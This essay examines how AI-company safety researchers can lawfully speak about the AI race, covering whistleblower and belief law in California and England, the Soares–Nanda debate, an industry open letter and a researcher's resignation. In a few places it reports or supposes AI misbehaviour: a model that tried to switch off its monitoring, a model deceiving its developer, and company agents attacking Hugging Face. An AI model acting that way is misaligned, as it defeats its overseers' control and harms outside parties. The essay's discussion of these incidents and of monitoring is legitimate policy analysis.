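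Most British whistleblowers should go to their employer or an official regulator first, because the Act protects a disclosure to a journalist only under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. This last condition does not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious. In every case, going to the press must have been reasonable in the circumstances.

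### Belief and *Higgs v Farmor's School*

British law may also protect the test sentence as the expression of a philosophical belief. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people for such beliefs, from their first day at work. Under *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on currently available information. The belief must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and be serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society.

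Tim Nicholson believed that humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and that people had a moral duty to prevent it. The tribunal accepted that his belief could qualify for protection, even though he based it on science. A researcher could describe a similar belief about AI, such as that it is wrong to expose people to a risk of extinction without their consent. But many researchers who want to halt AI development would change their minds if someone solved alignment. An employer would argue that these researchers hold an opinion based on current evidence rather than a protected belief, and would probably win against some of them. No appeal court is known to have decided whether a belief that AI development should stop qualifies.

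If a researcher's belief about AI is protected, *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) would limit how an employer could respond when the researcher expresses it. The school dismissed Kristie Higgs, a pastoral administrator, after she shared Facebook posts attacking the teaching of same-sex relationships and gender identity in schools. The Court of Appeal held that the dismissal was unlawful discrimination. An employer may not dismiss someone merely because the employer or a third party dislikes a protected belief they have expressed. It may act against an objectionable way of expressing the belief, but only if its response is proportionate.

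Earlier in the case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal listed the relevant factors, including the content and tone of the statement, how far it spread, the audience the employee expected, and any effect on other people's rights or the employer's business. A tribunal also considers whether the employee made clear that the view was personal, whether they had power over the people affected, whether the employer serves vulnerable people, and whether a milder penalty would have been enough. Higgs had posted on a personal account that didn't name the school, and the school had no evidence of actual damage to its reputation. A researcher's profile usually names the employer, but the test sentence is far milder than the posts Higgs shared and doesn't insult anyone.

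### Agreements that the law will not enforce

A company can't remove most of these rights by contract. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce an agreement that prevents the disclosures it protects. British law makes such a term void, and the EU directive also rules out waivers. US securities Rule 21F-17 forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible violations. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Commission that the company's agreements had required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. AIWI found no public record of whether the Commission acted.

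These rules protect reports to officials but leave the rest of a non-disparagement agreement intact. Labour law offers some further protection. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer could not offer severance pay in return for a broad promise not to criticise it. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Board also ruled against Meta's clauses. This protection does not normally extend to supervisors, and a later Board can reverse the policy.

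### Proving retaliation

Most of the penalties that worry researchers fall short of dismissal, and the law covers only some of them. Under California's leading case, *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a penalty must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. This includes treatment reasonably likely to damage someone's performance or prospects of promotion. Courts consider a series of small penalties together. Taking a researcher off model testing would probably qualify, but refusing permission for one interview probably wouldn't.

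English law has a lower threshold. In *Shamoon* (2003), the House of Lords held that a worker suffers a "detriment" if a reasonable worker would or might feel disadvantaged by what happened, although an unjustified sense of grievance is not enough. A researcher who is no longer allowed to speak about their own papers could probably meet this threshold. In both places, the researcher must also show that the law protects what they said.

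Under SB 53, an employee penalized after making a protected report first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty for legitimate, independent reasons. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that the same test applies under the state's general whistleblower law. An employee who broke a rule can therefore still win, unless the company proves that it would have dismissed them for that even without the report.

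Many other American claims use the test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which is harder on employees. The employee presents enough evidence to suggest an unlawful motive, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee then has to prove that this reason is a pretext. In California political-activity cases, section 98.6 of the Labor Code helps employees somewhat by presuming retaliation if the penalty came within 90 days of the protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

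In England, an employer has to show its reason for dismissing someone who has completed the qualifying period, which falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027. Newer employees can still claim that they were dismissed for whistleblowing, but have to prove it themselves. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented performance problems to get rid of a whistleblower, and a colleague who believed him dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the manager's hidden reason was the real reason for the dismissal. A company therefore can't always avoid liability by having someone who knows nothing about the dispute make the decision.

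### The six test cases in California and England

Suppose the researcher works either in San Francisco, for a company that SB 53 covers, or in London, with long enough service to claim unfair dismissal.

In the first case, the researcher says the test sentence at the end of an approved podcast. No whistleblower law applies in California or England. In California, the result is uncertain, because the researcher would have to argue that one sentence was political activity, and the company would answer that it was only controlling an appearance it had arranged. In England, a dismissal would probably be unfair, because a tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed someone for this, and a warning was the obvious alternative. If the company only withdrew permission for further interviews, a researcher in California would have a weak claim, and one in London would probably need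 to establish a protected belief.

The personal post in the second case is safer. A Californian company can't say that it arranged the appearance, and *Ali* favours the employee, though the sentence may still be too slight to count as promoting a cause. The facts are also closer to those of *Higgs*. A London researcher with only a month's service could claim ordinary unfair dismissal if the dismissal related to their political opinions, because Parliament removed the qualifying period for such cases in 2013.

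Signing an open letter calling for a halt, as in the third case, is easier to describe as political activity because the signatories are trying to persuade somebody. California law therefore probably protects the researcher more for signing the letter than for the podcast remark. The federal right to act together adds little protection unless the signatories also make a request about working conditions. English law treats the letter much as it treats the personal post.

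The long interviews in the fourth case are the clearest example of political activity, so California's statutes may protect this campaign more securely than a passing remark, even though it would annoy the employer far more. The company's best defence would be evidence that the interviews had made the researcher unable to do the job, not just that they had angered executives. English tribunals would give more weight to the campaign's length, tone and effect on colleagues, and a dismissal after warnings could well be fair.

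In the fifth case, the researcher repeats the sentence after a written instruction to stop. If the instruction forbids the opinion everywhere, it may violate California's ban on controlling employees' politics. If the employer only requires approval for interviews and enforces this evenly, it has a good defence. An English precedent also favours the employer. Richard Page, a non-executive director of an NHS trust, gave media interviews about his opposition to adoption by same-sex couples without informing the trust first, which it had asked him to do. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the trust had acted because of how he dealt with the media, not because of his belief. But the trust also feared that his remarks would put off gay patients, and an AI company would have trouble showing a similar concern.

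The sixth case is the warning about the planned release of a model that tried to switch off its monitoring. If the Californian researcher takes the warning to a newspaper, neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law protects them. If they take it to the attorney general, SB 53 probably protects them if they are a covered employee and can explain how the release might lead to a catastrophe. The test result alone may not be enough, because SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not cover disclosures to the press.

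The London researcher has a real chance of protection even after going to a newspaper, because the warning contains specific facts about a danger and the researcher could say that managers already knew and had decided to go ahead. A tribunal would still ask whether the researcher had raised the concern internally, how much confidential detail they needed to publish and whether a regulator could have dealt with the concern.

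## Staying silent, speaking or leaving

A safety researcher whose employer won't allow the test sentence in interviews can keep quiet and try to change the company from inside, say it anyway, press for a written rule, or resign and explain why. Soares and Nanda disagreed about which is best, largely because they differed on how much harm silence does outside the company and how much good an employee can do inside it.

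### How silence can mislead

Soares feared that podcast listeners who hear only optimism from researchers will infer that the experts accept the race. If legislators infer the same and do nothing, researchers who kept quiet because they expected the race to continue will seem to have been right. Soares called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's translation of his posts, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fear in private. He named nobody, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

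The argument holds even if a ban isn't achievable. Soares thought governments would behave somewhat more sensibly in many ways if they understood the danger. For example, he imagined countries sabotaging each other's superintelligence projects out of fear for their own lives, without any treaty. So a researcher who expects nobody to stop could still do some good by saying that stopping would be better.

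Nanda replied that audiences should expect company speakers to hold back. A made-up example shows how far this helps. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a podcast guest considers the race reckless. A guest who does would say so four times out of five if free to, and a guest who doesn't would never say it. If the guest says nothing, the chance that they privately consider the race reckless falls to

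(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent.

Now suppose the employer forbids the remark, and only one worried guest in 20 makes it anyway. After the same silence, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49 per cent,

which is almost where it started. A listener who knows about the rule learns nearly nothing from the silence, as Nanda would want, but a listener who thinks the guest can speak freely is badly misled. His advice therefore works only for people who know what each company forbids, and podcasts rarely open with that information.

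Nanda also doubted that more voices would change anything, since Geoffrey Hinton, who is far better known than any company's safety staff, had already warned of the danger. Even if half of all safety researchers at AI companies called for a halt, many of the others would honestly disagree, and policymakers would still face "a mess of disagreement". But a split among experts is itself important information for a legislator. In comments that Zvi reproduces, Soares later argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, officials would close it immediately. The analogy doesn't address Nanda's main doubt, which was whether a ban would work, because closing a bridge doesn't require China's agreement.

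Nanda's last reply was that influence inside the company is worth more. He argued that people who think a ban is the most important goal have little reason to work at an AI company, and that people who prefer gradual improvements have little reason to use their influence to demand one. This leaves out the people Ishual and Bagiński were writing for, who would prefer a ban, don't expect one and are working on the next best thing. A brief statement has few drawbacks for them unless the company penalises it. Soares was willing to believe that Nanda's own influence might justify his caution, but very sceptical that the same was true of everyone.

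### Alignmentwashing and influence

A company can be accused of alignmentwashing even if its safety work is genuine. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he considered moving to a safety role at Anthropic before resigning, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

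Soares accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether safety researchers do more harm by reassuring the public than good by working at the company. Nobody has measured either effect. One researcher leaving quietly probably changes neither much, because the company still has a safety team and can hire a replacement. The public becomes less reassured only if it hears why the researcher left. Alignmentwashing is therefore a better reason to speak than to leave, and becomes a reason to leave mainly when the company forbids the researcher to speak.

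Ishual and Bagiński suggested that people who expect to have influence imagine that, some years from now, they have either quit and regretted joining, or settled in and pushed for change much less than they had planned. They would then ask themselves how surprised they would be. Someone who wouldn't be very surprised should expect less from staying. A researcher can apply the exercise equally well to public speech by asking how surprised they would be if nobody noticed their remark.

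### What "Pacing the Frontier" tested

In September 2025, Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of AI company employees would ask the world to stop every company, including their own. Soares agreed that getting more than 50 might be hard. But he thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues thought was acceptable to say, and perhaps eventually what the company's head could say.

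Ten months later, far more than 50 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison recorded the count a few days later, and eventually at least 1,386.

This does not show that Nanda was wrong, because the signatories did not ask anyone to stop. Pacing the Frontier (2026) warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". But it says only that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks for the means to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

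Nanda signed the letter himself, explaining that a change of pace would need preparation and that having the option was "obviously good". Another signatory, at OpenAI, wrote that they did not favour stopping. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned AI, came much closer to the position Nanda had in mind, as he thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. When the letter had 1,171 signatories, its website showed only 76 personal comments, and many of the prominent ones asked for time or coordination. Nanda's estimate may well have been right.

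The number of signatures also depended heavily on the wording. Soares called the letter progress but complained of "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Zvi preferred that version too, but thought a lot of the signatories would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

It also mattered who else was signing. Andrew Trask estimated, in a count that Zvi reproduces, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI division. These are rough figures based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic's chief executive signed, which must have made signing feel safer there, but the company also attracts people who worry about AI. Zvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its employees may have been less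 worried or less free to sign.

The letter is better evidence that people learn from such statements. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, the effect Ishual and Bagiński had hoped for. Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the world's choices, largely because of the letter. One of Zvi's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that credible public signals give policymakers cover to act. Another expected no effect on US policy, recalling that physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little say in what followed.

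### Speech and events

Ngo thought events in Washington had already shown the limits of working quietly from inside. He said a sudden shift in opinion after ChatGPT's release displaced that approach there, and that a few principled people who speak honestly can have a large influence. Another participant objected that ChatGPT was a product anybody could try, so the shift showed that people change their minds when they see what AI can do, not that they change them because somebody was brave.

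The participant would have found it more convincing if the open letters of 2023 had changed the debate. One of these, a single sentence from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The participant believed this statement had done some good but didn't know how much. A co-author of the September 2025 post argued that it remains useful because people can still show the sentence and its list of signatories to officials to convince them that the worry isn't fringe.

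It is just as hard to separate the effects of speech from those of events in 2026. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face about two weeks before the letter appeared. These events probably did more than any statement to change people's minds. But a legislator can respond to such an attack by demanding better security or a slower race, and would want to know which the companies' own researchers favour.

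### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety. He had joined Anthropic from OpenAI only in May 2026, believing Anthropic was more open about safety. Mint reports that he shared his concerns with his managers and talked to Kokotajlo, who reportedly told him leaving was right. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave.

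His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports 169 million views five days after the resignation, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI had drawn in 2024. A view on X may mean only that somebody scrolled past. The two men made similar accusations, so much of the difference is probably due to what AI systems had done in the meantime.

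Like his Anthropic colleagues Hubinger and Marks, Dario Amodei backed Coxon. According to paddo, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown that same week, but Coxon deserves little credit for it, because senior people were already moving in this direction. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that no company could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

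Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Sanders had already proposed barring superintelligent models. Coxon's invitation to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October was a more direct result. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath at the same hearing, according to news.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). The Austrian site quotes Coxon as saying that the companies were extremely reckless, but also that "perhaps" some kind of slowdown at the frontier was necessary.

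Anthropic went ahead with its share offering, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. On its first day of trading, 19 November, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. He told the news agency AFP that only political action would slow the companies down (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He still had shares in OpenAI. Ten days earlier he had called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money. After this drew ridicule, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations.

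### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported the exchange in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

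This counts against the case for internal influence, because the employees did what its defenders recommend. They asked the people who could order a specific improvement to make it, without embarrassing the company in public. Nanda had argued that a strict press office reveals little about how the rest of a company listens, but here it was the company's leaders who refused. But he had also said that bad decisions were more likely at less bureaucratic companies such as OpenAI, so he might not expect the same at Google DeepMind.

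Better monitoring might have helped. In late October, OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). A replay is an easier test than real use because the engineers already knew what had happened. It is unclear whether the two employees had asked for anything like these monitors. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered their earlier letter in August.

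OpenAI employees had been raising other security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that staff took their complaints to senior leaders and the board, citing five people familiar with the matter. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. The company said it invests heavily in security. The earlier complaints may have helped managers decide what to fix, but the timing suggests that they acted because of the attack.

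Successful internal warnings rarely become news. If an executive delays a test for a week because a researcher asked, nothing goes wrong and no reporter hears about it, so the public record makes internal advocacy look less effective than it is. A failed warning can still be useful later if it is in writing. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the Times report would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over what its agents did.

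### Four ways to respond

Internal advocacy suits problems that the company can solve alone, such as poor monitoring. It has few drawbacks for the researcher, who keeps the access needed to notice the next problem. But outsiders don't know about the warning, so executives can refuse it without anyone else asking why. Employees are harder to refuse when they act together. Another of Zvi's readers observed that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as one did in 2023 when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return. But nearly the whole company signed that letter, and few safety requests could attract such support.

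A brief public statement makes more sense when the researcher wants every company to slow down. One remark will seldom change policy, but it lets colleagues, journalists and legislators know that at least one insider holds this view, and it makes the next remark less surprising. The risks to the researcher are mostly the informal ones that Nanda and Ngo described, and they are hard to predict. A well-known researcher will reach more people but usually has more influence inside the company to lose.

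Researchers could also ask for a written rule before speaking publicly. For example, they could ask the press office whether they may end an approved interview by saying they would rather every company stopped, if they add that this is a personal view. If the answer is yes, more timid colleagues can rely on it. If it is no, the researcher learns the rule before risking anything, and Ishual and Bagiński would want them to make the refusal public. People who know about the refusal can stop treating the silence of that company's researchers as approval.

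Asking is risky because many employers tolerate things that their lawyers would never approve in writing, so a researcher who asks might lose a freedom that everyone had quietly enjoyed. It is safer for several people to ask together, particularly if some are senior. Someone who already comments freely, like the Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium, might sensibly choose not to ask.

Resigning and giving reasons can draw far more attention, as Coxon found, but a researcher can do it only once at each company. It also ends their access, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. Soares preferred it to staying at a company that lets researchers give interviews only if they never say that stopping would be better. He expected such departures to make news and help others speak, and he thought a safety researcher could do work at least as good elsewhere, for instance at Anthropic. That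 is probably true for researchers with other offers, but less so for those whose research needs a particular company's unreleased models or whose visa depends on the job. Resignation is hardest to justify when the researcher has never asked whether they could speak publicly and keep their job.

### Ngo's test

Ngo suggested finding risks worth taking by looking for an act that the company's leaders would clearly be unjust to fire someone for. Even the punishment would then be "a win", presumably because it would show everyone what they were like.

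Most people would think it unjust to dismiss a safety researcher for politely saying at the end of a podcast, as a personal opinion, that the AI race is reckless. But many reasonable people would side with the employer if the researcher gave a campaign of long interviews against the company's instructions. They would also side with the employer if the researcher published confidential test results, unless the danger was serious enough to make them forgive the leak.

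The test helps with vague fear, which was Ngo's own problem at OpenAI. If a researcher can name an act that the company could not punish without disgracing itself, the company probably won't punish it. Another commenter similarly argued that firing several employees for posting honest opinions about AI risk would be huge news, so they would probably keep their jobs.

But this assumes the public would know why the company had acted. An employer can cite a different reason, and outsiders still can't tell whose account of the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 is right. It can also take away interviews or projects, a penalty too small to make news. Even if a dismissal improves public understanding, the researcher still loses a salary. The test works best for someone who has savings and a clean record of handling confidential information, and whose statement is so simple that nobody could mistake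 it for a leak.

### Pressure to say what one does not believe

One commenter predicted that if speaking out became the norm, some researchers might do it to protect their reputations, and compared this to the statements on social justice that people already felt obliged to make. Another shared the worry but thought the field was "pretty far from that world". That was probably right in 2025, since so few employees had said anything.

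The co-author who defended the proposal compared the norm to one against taking all the pizza at a conference. Nobody threatens the person who does it, but they get dirty looks and a reputation. Unlike taking the pizza, though, secretly wanting a ban isn't visible to others. Ishual and Bagiński directed their request only at people who secretly want one, but their suspicion would fall on everyone who joins an AI company and stays quiet, including people who think a ban is a bad idea and don't care to argue about it. The easiest way to escape suspicion would be to say what is expected.

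An insider's statement is useful to a legislator because the speaker had little to gain by making it. If researchers gained admiration for calling for a ban and lost it by staying quiet, their honesty would suffer and legislators would learn less from each call. Employers would also have a better excuse to ignore the researchers.

A norm that protects honest statements of any kind avoids most of this. In a comment on the September 2025 post, an OpenAI employee who opposed any ban or pause supported Leo Gao in speaking his mind, and wanted AI companies to have a culture in which employees felt free to do so. The commenter who thought that world was far off also cared more about whether safety researchers could disagree with their employers in public than about whether they called for a pause. Under such a norm, a researcher asked about the race could say that it is reckless, that it is justified,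 or that they haven't made up their mind.
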